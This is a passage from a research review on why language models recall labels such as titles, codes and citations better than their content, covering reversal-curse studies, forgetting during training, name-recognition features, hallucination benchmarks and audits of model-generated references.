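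In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues argue that the reversal curse persists even with trillions of training tokens, because most facts are rare and may never appear in the opposite order. They got much better results by also training on text with the word order reversed but names left intact. The training method also matters. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, which learns by filling in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%.

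Training that lets a model answer reversed questions may still not give it a single fact that it can use in both directions. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) compared several training methods on four reversal tests. Models succeeded only when training had made them predict the item that answered the reverse question. Their internal states suggested that they stored the two directions as separate entries.

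A model may therefore have to learn separately that the code for tremor is HP:0001337 and that HP:0001337 means tremor. That would help explain why GPT-4o gave some correct codes for phenotype terms but no correct terms for codes. The direction a model learns better should depend on the kind of label. In a statute, the article number comes before the rule, so the model is trained to predict the content from the label. In a scientific paper, the citation usually follows the claim, so the model is trained to predict the label from the content.

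### Repeated titles as links

Ordinary text may reduce the reversal problem by repeating its labels. *RECALL* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2025) trained a two-layer model on sequences such as 79, 155, 264, 79, in which the first number returned at the end. Given 264, the model produced 79 and then 155, although 155 had come before 264 in training. The repeated 79 led the model back to the start of the sequence, and it could continue forwards from there.

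Nwadike and colleagues suggest that titles work in the same way. "Star-Spangled Banner" appears 73 times in the Wikipedia article on the American national anthem, and each occurrence could lead a model from one part of the text to another. In their experiments, the link became less reliable when the repeated number had several possible continuations. The model produced the right one half the time when there were two and a quarter of the time when there were four. A distinctive title should therefore make a better link than "Article 48", which appears in many laws.

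Nwadike and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B on famous poems, songs and speeches. Models often fail to name the line before a given line. The researchers first asked for the surrounding lines, then asked the model to find the preceding one in its own answer. This worked for every text they tried. It is good evidence that recitation helps large models as well as small ones, but it doesn't show that repeated titles are responsible. The model may recite the passage forwards and read off the answer, as GPT2-large did. The researchers acknowledge that it is hard to trace a large model's recall to particular repeated phrases in its training data.

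### Learning the format before the facts

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a 44-million-parameter model on biographies like those Allen-Zhu and Li used. The model first learned which values were common for each kind of fact, such as which universities people attend. Its performance then stayed flat for a long time, at the best level possible from these frequencies alone, without information about any individual. It learned who had attended which university only after this flat period, whose length grew almost in proportion to the number of people. The researchers found the same three phases with other model sizes and training settings.

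This is direct evidence that models can learn a format before they learn which labels are correct. If training stopped during the flat period, the model would give a plausible university for every person, but usually the wrong one.

With further training, as the model started learning about individuals, it also began to give confident but wrong values for people it had never seen. It was less confident about these people than about those it knew, so its probabilities still gave some indication that the answers might be wrong.

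### Forgetting during further training

Zucchet and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on new people. Within a few hundred steps, it lost much of what it had learned about the original people and learned very little about the new ones. Mixing old biographies into the new data reduced the forgetting but did not prevent the initial drop in recall.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, studied forgetting under more realistic conditions. They resumed pretraining the 1- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo, an open model, and inserted 120 passages about invented subjects. Some passages appeared once, some ten times in identical form, and some ten times in different wordings. They tracked the probability the models assigned to short phrases in the original sentence, in a paraphrase, and in a sentence that required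 combining several facts from the passage.

Each exposure raised the probabilities, which then declined until the next one. The original sentence gained most and the combined facts least. The loss was roughly proportional to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so it was fast at first and then slowed. Chang and colleagues expressed its speed as a constant, with higher values meaning faster forgetting. These are the figures for the 7-billion-parameter model partway through pretraining:

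| What the model had to predict | After identical copies | After varied wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase in the original sentence | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Phrase in a paraphrase | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Phrase that combines several facts | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Identical copies produced larger gains but faster losses, and after 2,000 steps the model was at a similar level with either method. The model lost the original wording and its paraphrase at about the same speed, so this experiment is little evidence that models lose exact wording long before they lose the gist.

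Chang and colleagues infer that a model learns a fact only if the fact recurs before the model has lost its gain from the previous exposure. If the interval is too long, the model never learns the fact, however long training lasts. This could explain why models learn labels but not the content attached to them. In the earlier example, 2,000 pages mention an article and 40 reproduce it in full. If training takes 500,000 steps, the label recurs every 250 steps on average and the full text every 12,500. If the longest interval that allows learning lies between those two, the model will learn the article's number but never its wording. That limit is uncertain, and Chang and colleagues expect it to vary with the type of fact.

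Models can forget a text even after seeing it many times. In *Hubble* (2025), researchers inserted passages 256 times during pretraining, and the models began to forget them once the insertions stopped. Models that received the insertions early remembered less of them by the end of training than models that received them late.

A model that answers a question wrongly may still retain some of the relevant knowledge. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers taught a model a series of facts by repeating statements of them. By the end, it could not answer any test question about some of the earlier facts. Yet statements of those facts kept about 69% of their gain in log-probability, the logarithm of the probability the model gives them. In most failures, the model answered with the newest fact it had learned. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026)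 cites work reporting that brief retraining on a few old examples, or a different prompt, can sometimes restore an ability that seemed lost.

Later training can make a label easier to recall. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) describes 177 email addresses that a model could reproduce only after further training on other text. When the researchers removed text that overlapped with the names in those addresses and repeated the training, the model could reproduce only 10 of them. An email address often contains its owner's name, so training on text that includes the name can make the address easier to recall, even if the text never mentions the address.

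No published experiment seems to track labels and their content separately through further training. Research on forgetting usually measures the loss of a task, a dataset or an individual fact, according to *When the Same Musical Knowledge Forgets Differently* (2026). The closest experiment is in *DSI++* (2022), where models learned to give the identifier of a document and then had to learn identifiers for new documents. Models of every size tested forgot many of the old identifiers. Among structured identifiers, they forgot fewer when the structure reflected the documents' meaning than when it was arbitrary. *DSI++* did not measure how much of the documents' content the models still knew.

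A direct test would be to train a model on labelled passages, then on unrelated text, and check at intervals whether it could still produce each passage's label, wording and gist. The labels would need to include both titles and arbitrary codes, since existing results suggest that the model would forget codes sooner.

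## Finished models: frequency, access and the recognition of names

Researchers who study a finished model can count how often something appears in publicly released training data, compare different ways of asking for the same fact, and examine the model's internal state while it answers. They can't choose what the model learned from, but their studies cover larger models and more natural text than the training experiments do. Few of these studies set out to compare labels with content, so most of their evidence on that comparison is indirect.

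### The effect of frequency

Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues measured how repetition affects verbatim recall in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022). They tested models of up to 6 billion parameters that had trained on the Pile, a public text collection, by giving them the start of passages from it. A passage counted as memorised if the model produced the next 50 tokens exactly. Each tenfold increase in the number of copies of a passage raised the share of passages memorised by a similar amount. Larger models memorised more, and the largest could reproduce about 1% of the collection.

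Longer prompts helped too. On a test set with a wide range of copy counts, the largest model completed 33% of passages from a 50-token prompt and 65% from a 450-token prompt. A very short prompt, such as a label, therefore misses much of what a model has memorised.

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) studied facts instead of passages. For each trivia question, they counted the training documents that mention both its subject and its answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of questions with around ten such documents and more than 55% of those with 10,000. When they retrained a smaller model without some of these documents, it did worse on the corresponding questions, so the relationship is probably causal.

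Training data is rarely public, so Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) used Wikipedia page views in *When Not to Trust Language Models* to estimate how often a subject appears in it. They asked about 14,000 questions on subjects of varying popularity. Larger models did better mainly on popular subjects. Retrieval helped more than a larger model did on obscure subjects.

These results support the argument that repetition improves recall, but none of them separates how often a label appeared in the training data from how often its content did. Carlini and colleagues counted copies of whole passages, Kandpal and colleagues counted documents that contain both question and answer, and page views measure interest in a subject as a whole.

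### Text that a model can work out

A model can also reproduce text exactly without having memorised it, if the text follows a pattern. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, tried to separate such cases from real memory. They used Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile, and a list of every sequence from which a model could produce 32 tokens exactly after reading the previous 32. They then sorted these sequences into three categories:

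- *Recitation* covers text with at least six copies in the training data, such as software licences and Bible verses.
- *Reconstruction* covers text with fewer copies that follows a simple template, either repeating the same words or counting upwards.
- *Recollection* covers everything else.

| Category | Sequences, 70-million-parameter model | Sequences, 12-billion-parameter model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
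| Recitation | 362,550 | 1,566,369 | 4.3 times |
| Reconstruction | 30,430 | 55,114 | 1.8 times |
| Recollection | 18,468 | 249,733 | 13.5 times |

The closest evidence here on headings and section numbers comes from templates. When the models reconstructed ordinary language rather than code, the text was often a chapter index. One such index, a list of numbers from 28-63 to 28-78, appeared only three times in the training data. A model can continue a list like this by counting from the first few numbers, so, as Prashanth and colleagues point out, it can reproduce the list perfectly even if the list was not in its training data. The small model was already good at continuing such patterns, which is why reconstruction grew so little with model size.

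If a model lists the sections of a statute by counting upwards, most of the numbers will exist, because legislators also number sections in order. But the model may include a repealed section or continue past the end of the statute. A reader who checks a few of the numbers will probably find that they are real, but will learn almost nothing about whether the model remembers the sections.

The templates in this study cover only sequences that repeat or count, so a highly predictable series of headings such as "Introduction", "Methods" and "Results" would not qualify as reconstruction. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) propose a broader category. They call a memorised sequence *guessed* if the first half largely determines the second, and *recalled* otherwise.

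To test whether these categories reflect real differences inside the model, Dentan and colleagues trained classifiers to identify a sequence's category from Pythia's attention weights alone. These weights determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. On the hardest category, the classifiers scored 89.0 out of 100 when the options were guessed, recalled and not memorised. They scored 64.7 when the options were the three categories of Prashanth and colleagues plus not memorised. Having four options makes the task harder, but allowing for this did not remove the gap.

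The two studies disagree about text with few copies. In Prashanth and colleagues' counts, recollection, meaning the memorisation of such text, makes up about 13% of what the largest model memorised, although the percentage printed beside the counts is 11.34%. Dentan and colleagues suspect that memory for text seen only a few times may be an illusion. The classifiers often mistook recollected sequences for other kinds of memorised text, and earlier work found that most recollected text has near-copies elsewhere in the training data or follows a template that the definition missed.

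Recollected sequences often come from legal or religious documents, and Prashanth and colleagues conjecture that the model memorises small differences between versions. One of their examples explains when a state court's decision is contrary to federal law, and ends with a citation to *Williams v. Taylor*, 529 U.S. 362. The sequence had only five exact copies, but many judgments probably quote the same sentence with slightly different surrounding text. The model may therefore have been trained on that citation far more often than the count suggests.

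Prashanth and colleagues also found that an unusual prompt makes memorisation more likely, except for templates. Their explanation is that an unusual string often appears before only one continuation, so it works as an index to that text. This also gives reason to expect distinctive titles to work better than article numbers. They cite a 2022 study in which models memorised nouns and numbers before other words, apparently because these identify individual passages. This fairly directly supports the claim that models learn labels early, although many nouns and numbers are part of the content.

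### Facts that are stored but hard to recall

A model that gives the wrong content for a label may never have learned the content, or may have learned it but failed to retrieve it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, developed a way to distinguish these failures without access to the model's parameters. They tested 13 Google and OpenAI models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and graded more than 4 million answers.

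One of their examples is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To test whether a model had encoded a fact like this, they gave it the Wikipedia text up to the word that completes the fact. In one version the model had to continue the text, and in the other it had to answer a question about the missing word. They sampled eight answers to each version and counted the fact as encoded if more than half of the gradable answers to either version were correct. The models had to answer without written reasoning so that they could not infer the fact from other encoded facts.

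To test recall, they removed the Wikipedia text and asked the model four questions. Two were about where Oasis first played, in different wordings, and two were about which band first played at the Boardwalk. The model passed only if it answered all four correctly more than half the time.

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models, among the strongest tested, had encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed the recall test on 25–33% of all the facts without reasoning and on 11–12% with it. Recall failures accounted for more than 70% of the facts GPT-5.2 got wrong.

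Part of this gap comes from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tests, but as recalled only if it answers all four recall questions correctly. If the model had a 93% chance of answering each recall question correctly, and these chances were independent, it would get all four right only 75% of the time. Calderon and colleagues chose these rules because one success is enough to show that a fact is stored, whereas reliable knowledge shouldn't depend on how someone asks. Their main conclusions held when they required more or fewer correct answers per question. For each fact in the "25–33% not recalled", the model failed at least one of the four questions, but it may have answered the other three correctly.

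Model size affected storage more than recall. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the 1-billion-parameter model had failed to encode 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter model. But as the models grew, more of their errors involved facts they had encoded. Without reasoning, models failed to recall up to 40% of all the facts despite having encoded them.

Rare facts were harder for models to recall than to store. Calderon and colleagues compared the fifth of their facts that came from the most-viewed Wikipedia pages with the fifth that came from the least-viewed. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a gap of 5 points. Among the encoded facts, recall differed by more than 21 points. This changes how to interpret the earlier frequency studies, which many researchers had taken as evidence that models lack the capacity to store rare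 facts.

| Encoded facts | Recalled without reasoning | Recalled with or without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Popular pages, Gemini 3 Pro | 84.6% | 95.9% |
| Rarely viewed pages, Gemini 3 Pro | 63.3% | 83.4% |
| Questions in the order of the text, GPT-5 | 82.9% | About 95% |
| Questions in reverse order, GPT-5 | 74% | About 93% |

The lower rows of the table show a milder form of the reversal curse that Berglund and colleagues first demonstrated. But when the questions were multiple-choice, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. The models could often pick the right answer to a reverse question even when they couldn't produce it, so they must have learned some connection in that direction. Wording made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons.

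In the models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but could not recall directly, and no more than about 20% of those it had not encoded. Reasoning also made these models' correct answers more consistent, which is evidence against the possibility that it merely makes answers more varied, so that one of the eight is right by luck. Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mostly helps a model find what it has stored, perhaps by first writing down related facts. Similarly, GPT2-large could give a passage's second sentence only after reciting the first. When the researchers merely prompted the Gemma 3 models to reason step by step, most were more likely to give a correct answer at least once, but fewer gave one consistently.

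These findings don't extend easily to the text of a law or the argument of a paper, because the answers are people, places, dates, works and other short items that could each serve as a label. A model might encode the year of a statute and the name of the minister who proposed it without encoding the wording of any of its articles. Wikipedia is also a favourable source, since developers are likely to include it in training data and its subjects are relatively prominent. For an obscure regulation, missing knowledge may still be the main problem.

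The study suggests a way to investigate errors about content. If a model misstates Article 48, a tester could give it the text of Articles 45 to 47 and the heading of Article 48, then ask it to continue. If the model writes the correct rule, it had stored the rule, but the article number alone was too weak a prompt. If it fails, the rule may be missing, although a long passage gives the model many more opportunities for error than a name does.

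### Words that a model recognises but cannot name

This report is about models that produce a label but get its content wrong. *Knowing Without Naming* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite failure, in which a model is given the content (a dictionary definition) and can't produce the label (the word it defines). The researchers tested six open models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on 1,503 English and 903 Chinese words. They paraphrased the definitions so that a model couldn't just match them to a dictionary entry.

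For example, when researchers asked Qwen2.5-72B for the word for the belief that countries should manage their international relations independently, it answered "isolationism" in all 21 attempts. The correct answer was "unilateralism", which the model did choose when given four options, whatever their order. It also answered correctly in all 20 attempts when the researchers added that the word began with "u".

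The models failed all 21 attempts on 15–29% of the English words and 57–72% of the Chinese ones. These rates are probably higher than they would be for everyday vocabulary, because Xia and colleagues designed the collection to produce failures. Among the words a model failed to name, recognised words outnumbered unrecognised ones by 11.2 to 1 in English and 4.9 to 1 in Chinese.

A model can pass a multiple-choice test by ruling out bad options, without having stored the answer. Xia and colleagues tested for this by replacing the correct word with the wrong word that best fitted the definition. The models chose this substitute 28–41% of the time. They chose the correct word, when it was offered, 48–61 percentage points more often, so elimination probably explains only part of their success.

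When four of the models took a harder test, in which they had to choose among more similar options and also define the word correctly, the ratios fell considerably, to 3.9 to 1 in English and 1.7 to 1 in Chinese. Under the strictest way of counting, the English ratio was 1.7 to 1, and in Chinese the models recognised fewer than half of the words. So the evidence for recognition without naming is much stronger in English.

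Hints provide better evidence, because the model has to produce the word itself:

| What the model received after failing 21 times | English words produced | Chinese words produced |
|---|---|---|
| Another 20 attempts, no hint | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| The correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
| A wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

The hint may help the model retrieve the word, or it may narrow a search through all the words it knows. Xia and colleagues could not fully separate these explanations. Either way, the model must have stored the word. Given the first letter of an invented English word, the models never produced that word in 1,600 trials.

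When shown the words, the models could define them, though less accurately for words they had failed to name. For vocabulary, going from label to content can therefore be easier than going from content to label. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern with phenotype codes, giving some correct codes for terms but no correct terms for codes. A likely reason is that an ordinary word appears in thousands of training sentences that reveal its meaning, though few define it, while a phenotype code appears mostly beside its term.

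Hints may not help with codes. Xia and colleagues tried the same method on 300 facts that were not vocabulary, and it recovered only 2% of the answers. Every Human Phenotype Ontology code begins with "HP:", so that prefix can't help a model choose between codes. Giving the first few digits would rule out some alternatives, but the model would still have to recall the rest.

Models were poor at reporting which words they could recognise. Xia and colleagues let them answer that a word was on the tip of their tongue, and the models gave this answer about equally often for words they later recognised and words they did not. Their ratings of how likely they were to recognise a word also barely predicted whether they could name it. Variation among 20 sampled answers was a better predictor but not a reliable one, since Qwen2.5-72B gave the same wrong answer about unilateralism every time.

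### How a familiar name can prevent a refusal

Whether a model reports that it lacks the content for a label may depend partly on whether it recognises the label. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs of recognition inside Google's Gemma 2 models and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state into many components called features. Some features correspond to a topic or property that people can identify.

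The study tested the model on the names of athletes, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got every fact wrong. Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, and the same features made this distinction for all four kinds of name. "Michael Jordan" activated a known-name feature, while the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the invented film title "20 Angry Men" activated an unknown-name feature.

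To find out whether these features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues changed their strength while the chat version of Gemma 2 2B answered questions:

- Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model decline to answer almost every time, even about a famous basketball player.
- Strengthening the known-name feature made it decline slightly less often. Asked about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, it now invented an answer.
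- Altering the model's parameters so that it could no longer represent the unknown-name feature made it decline much less often.

The features also affect how the model looks up facts. In Gemma 2, early parts of the network gather the words of a name into its last token. Later parts then move facts from that token to the place where the model writes its answer. These later parts attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced this attention, even when the name was familiar, and strengthening the known-name feature increased it.

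These interventions were large, around twice the normal size of the model's internal state at that point. Their effects were also weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B than in the smallest model. A more important limit here is that the study counted a name as known when the model got at least two facts about it right, so recognising the name and knowing the content went together. Ferrando and colleagues excluded names for which the model got just one fact right, and these are closer to a familiar label with missing content.

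Experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, come closer to that case. When a user asks a question, features that lead the model to decline are active by default. A familiar name activates other features that suppress them. For example, the model answered "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name.

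To test this explanation, researchers activated the familiar-name features in the question about Batkin. The model then named an apparently random sport, which in some trials was chess. When they suppressed the same features in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes gave a word that suggested uncertainty. The default seems to come from later training, since Haiku wrote "Pickleball" when it was given a sentence about Batkin's sport to complete outside the format of a conversation.

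The same mechanism may explain some false citations. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, its response was that it could not confidently name one. Some familiar-name features were active for Karpathy, though less strongly than for Jordan, and suppressing them enough made the model decline to name a paper.

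In this example, recognising the author's name seems to have been enough to make the model answer, although it could not connect the name to a correct paper. The title it gave was real, so checking only that the paper exists would not have exposed the error. But this is a single case, and the experiments explain only part of the model's behaviour. Activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make Haiku decline to answer about Jordan, and many of the interventions had interesting effects only when they were very strong. The results make it plausible that familiar labels encourage guessing, but they do not establish how often this happens.

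Models also contain some information about whether a particular answer will be wrong. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in an earlier Gemma model that tended to be active before errors and on text about undisclosed or unknown information. Comparing the feature's activation for a right answer and a wrong one identified the wrong one about 73% of the time, where chance is 50%. This is better than judging by the name alone, but it would still miss many errors.

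### How often leading models guess

Recent models differ greatly in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a set of factual questions on business, health, law, software, science and the humanities. A model gains a point for a correct answer, loses a point for a wrong one and gets nothing for declining. In the scoring scheme that Kalai and colleagues proposed, this penalty corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more likely right than wrong.

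The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, answers 10 wrongly and declines 30, its rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%. The measure does not distinguish labels from content.

The original version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* test had 6,000 questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51% at maximum effort, compared with 92% for its predecessor. Accuracy rose only modestly, so the newer model improved mostly by declining more often when it didn't know the answer.

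In October, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so scores from before and after the change are not comparable. On the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. The next lowest is 8%, from LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters, so a model can rarely guess and still not know much.

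Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and the highest overall score, at 67. The difference implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. That is roughly 57% of the 21% it did not get right, and this proportion is its hallucination rate. Fable 5.2 makes few errors because it gets so many questions right, but when it doesn't give the right answer, it is more likely to give a wrong one than to decline.

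## Citations: which parts are right, and whether the source supports the claim

Several studies have compared how accurately models give each part of a reference. Fewer have checked whether the cited paper supports the sentence that cites it, which usually matters more to the reader.

### One hundred references from GPT-4.1

Niimi asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics. The model had no search tool, and Niimi told it to leave a field blank if it was unsure. Niimi looked up all 100 references by hand in Google Scholar. Fifteen were completely correct, 68 matched a real paper but got some details wrong, and 17 matched no known paper.

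Niimi used citation counts as a proxy for exposure counts. For references to real papers, Niimi scored how closely the model's details resembled the true ones, with 1 meaning practically identical. The score had a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of the citation count and rose by about 0.2 for each tenfold increase in citations.

Niimi also split the references at the median citation count of 818, and the more-cited half was considerably more accurate. Part of that difference is automatic, because a paper that doesn't exist has no citations. The reported averages imply that at least 14 of the 17 invented references fell in the less-cited half. The correlation of 0.75 avoids this problem because it excludes invented papers.

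In the study, the model starts to shift from assembling a plausible reference to recalling a real one when a paper has about 90 citations, and it reproduces references almost word for word above 1,248 citations. Niimi's *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025), a shorter paper on the same 100 references, gave rounder thresholds of 100 and 1,000.

Neither threshold is sharp. The lower one is the midpoint of a fitted curve that rises slowly, from 24% of its full height at 10 citations to 80% at 1,248. The upper one is the lowest citation count in the group of near-perfect references. It doesn't guarantee accuracy, since Niimi's examples of errors involve papers with 2,613, 3,143, 12,218 and 19,612 citations.

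### Which details the model learned first

Niimi checked seven fields in each of the 68 partly correct references and compared their accuracy with the paper's citation count:

| Field | Correlation with citation count | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Title | 0.60 | Improves from low citation counts |
| First author | 0.50 | Improves from low citation counts |
| Co-authors | 0.57 | Almost always wrong below about 1,000 citations |
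| Journal | 0.37 | Almost always wrong below about 1,000 citations |
| Pages | 0.31 | Unreliable even for highly cited papers |
| Volume | 0.25 | Unreliable even for highly cited papers |
| Year | 0.04 | No relationship |

Niimi's explanation is that people mention titles and first authors in many places, but rarely give co-authors, journals or page numbers outside reference lists. This fits the theory that repetition determines what a model learns first.

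However, the method favoured titles. Niimi decided whether a paper existed mainly by its title, so a reference with only the title right would stay in the comparison, while one with the right authors, journal and pages but the wrong title might be counted as invented and dropped. The test for co-authors was also stricter than the test for first authors, because the model had to get every name right.

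The result for years is the least convincing. Niimi concludes that the model had hardly learned them and guessed when a topic was most active. But a correlation near zero means only that accuracy did not change with citation count, which would also happen if the model usually got the year right at every citation count. The shorter paper lists the year among the details that tended to be right in partly correct references.

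The prompt may also have influenced the years, because it contained a request for "recent" papers and an example dated 2023. In all four errors that Niimi prints in full, the model gave 2023, although the real papers came out between 2020 and 2022. The model may have copied the year from the example or chosen one that looked recent.

These results cover one model, one discipline and 100 references. The model also selected the papers itself, and most were well known, so the study provides little evidence about obscure ones.

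### A reference blended from several papers

The most-cited paper among Niimi's printed errors is about generative adversarial networks, a method for generating images. The researcher Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published "Generative adversarial nets" at a conference in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in *Communications of the ACM* in 2020. GPT-4.1 produced this:

| Field | GPT-4.1's reference | The 2020 paper |
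|---|---|---|
| Title | Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives | Generative adversarial networks |
| Journal | Communications of the ACM | Communications of the ACM |
| Year | 2023 | 2020 |
| Volume and issue | 66 (2) | 63 (11) |
| Pages | 84–96 | 139–144 |

The authors and journal are right for the 2020 paper. The title begins like the 2014 paper and ends like a survey article. The year and volume are both wrong but consistent with each other, since a journal that publishes one volume a year and reached volume 63 in 2020 would reach 66 in 2023. A reader checking the details for consistency would therefore find no problem. The reference scored 0.914 for similarity.

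Niimi calls this memory interference, in which the model merges several well-known papers with similar titles and authors. Niimi compares it to a mathematical model of memory in which two similar stored patterns can combine into a false one, but did not examine GPT-4.1's internal state. If the analogy is right, more citations may not prevent such errors when the papers resemble each other.

### Three models that could search

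*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash in 2026 with web search on. The researchers gave each model the title and first author of 931 papers and asked for the full reference in BibTeX, a standard format for storing references. The models got 83.6% of the details right, but only 50.9% of the references were correct in every field.

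In the study, the models gave the correct first author 91.1% of the time, the correct title 80.6%, the correct DOI 75.5% and the correct issue number 72.0%. This differs from earlier work, which the study summarises as finding that titles are the most accurate field and DOIs the least. Although the prompt included the titles, they scored lower than years and venues, mainly because the models made small changes to them. Author accuracy fell to about 80% when the researchers required every surname instead of just the first.

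| Field | Highly cited papers | Little-cited papers | Papers from 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First author | 97.3% | 90.4% | 79.8% |
| Title | 90.6% | 74.4% | 71.6% |
| Year | 98.7% | 88.3% | 67.0% |
| Venue | 97.4% | 88.0% | 67.0% |
| Pages | 93.2% | 74.9% | 41.4% |
| DOI | 90.0% | 73.0% | 52.2% |

Years were more accurate for highly cited papers, contrary to Niimi's result. Page numbers varied most between the three groups, which agrees with Niimi's finding that they are hard to learn.

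The researchers infer that models rely heavily on memory even when they can search, but well-known papers are also easier to find online. GPT-5's accuracy on AI papers fell from 59.7% for 2025 papers to 34.6% for 2026 papers, although its training data ended before both years. The researchers attribute this drop to search engines not having indexed the newest papers yet. The table therefore reflects both what models remember and what they can find.

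Some errors came from finding the wrong paper. When a model got the author, year or type of publication wrong, it usually got the venue and DOI wrong too. In other references, only one field was wrong.

DOIs are particularly hard to reconstruct because much of each one is arbitrary. In *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a model had to fill in database records for 50 publications. It left the DOI blank for 38 and gave a wrong one for the other 12. Eight of the wrong DOIs did not resolve, and four led to other records.

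### Why estimates of false references vary so much

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, collected 69,557 references from ten mostly small or mid-sized models without search and checked them against three databases. The share that failed ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. *GhostCite* tested 13 models, nearly all from 2025, and found failure rates from 14.23% for DeepSeek V3.1 to 94.93% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B.

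These rates depend on how much of a reference has to be right. One of GPT-4.1's references in Niimi's study gave the exact title of a real paper, "Self-Supervised Learning: Generative or Contrastive", but the wrong authors, journal and year. Niimi counted it as partly correct. *GhostCite* compares only titles, so it would count the reference as valid. Naser's score gives 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year, and a reference needs 80 to pass. This reference would score about 60 and count as a hallucination.

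| Study | Search | What a reference needs to pass | References that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niimi | Off | A real paper, judged mainly by title | 17% |
| Naser | Off | 80 of 100 points for title, authors and year | 11.4–56.8% |
| *GhostCite* | Off and on | A title at least 90% similar to a real one | 14.23–94.93% |
| *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* | On | Every applicable field correct | 49.1% |

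Most of the references that failed Naser's test were distorted versions of real ones. About 58% of these failures scored between 65 and 79 points. Another model searched the web for 75 references in that range and judged 71 to be real. Only 6% of the failures had no detectable resemblance to a real publication. Lowering the pass mark from 80 to 65 reduces the failure rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 from 56.8% to 22.8%.

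The audit's overall failure rate, 41.7% of references, also makes models look better at recalling references than they are. The rate was 55.0% when Naser asked for important older papers and 74.1% for recent ones, so the total must include easier tasks. In some prompts, the models only had to choose papers from a list that Naser supplied.

Naser also concludes that models invent references only when asked for them, because none of 3,030 answers in a control condition contained any. But the prompts in that condition told the models not to cite papers, so the result doesn't show what they would do without that instruction.

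*GhostCite* required models to give an exact number of references and forbade explanations, so a model that remembered three papers on a subject still had to supply ten, twenty or thirty. The share of references that were false rose with later publication dates, from 27.61% of those dated 2000 to 98.75% of those dated 2025.

Switching on search and step-by-step reasoning made little difference on average, with 52.65% of references failing without them and 54.78% with them, though GPT-5's failure rate rose from 42.54% to 58.97%. The researchers controlled these settings through another company's interface, which may not have provided each developer's full search system, so the results are weak evidence about how well search works in ordinary chatbots.

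Real references tend to recur when someone repeats the question. In Naser's audit, 88.9% of references that a model gave in at least two of three attempts passed the check, compared with 28.6% of those it gave once. False references also listed fewer authors and rarely included "et al.", which fits Niimi's finding that models learn co-authors late. These patterns can help identify suspicious references, but they give no information about the papers' content.

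### Models as citation checkers

*GhostCite* also tested whether models can recognise a false reference. Each of the 13 models judged 50 valid and 50 invalid references from published papers, one at a time, with search switched on. They were right 38% of the time on average, below the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5 scored 36%. Baidu's ERNIE scored highest, at 56%, but it rejected 44 of the 50 valid references as well as all the invalid ones.

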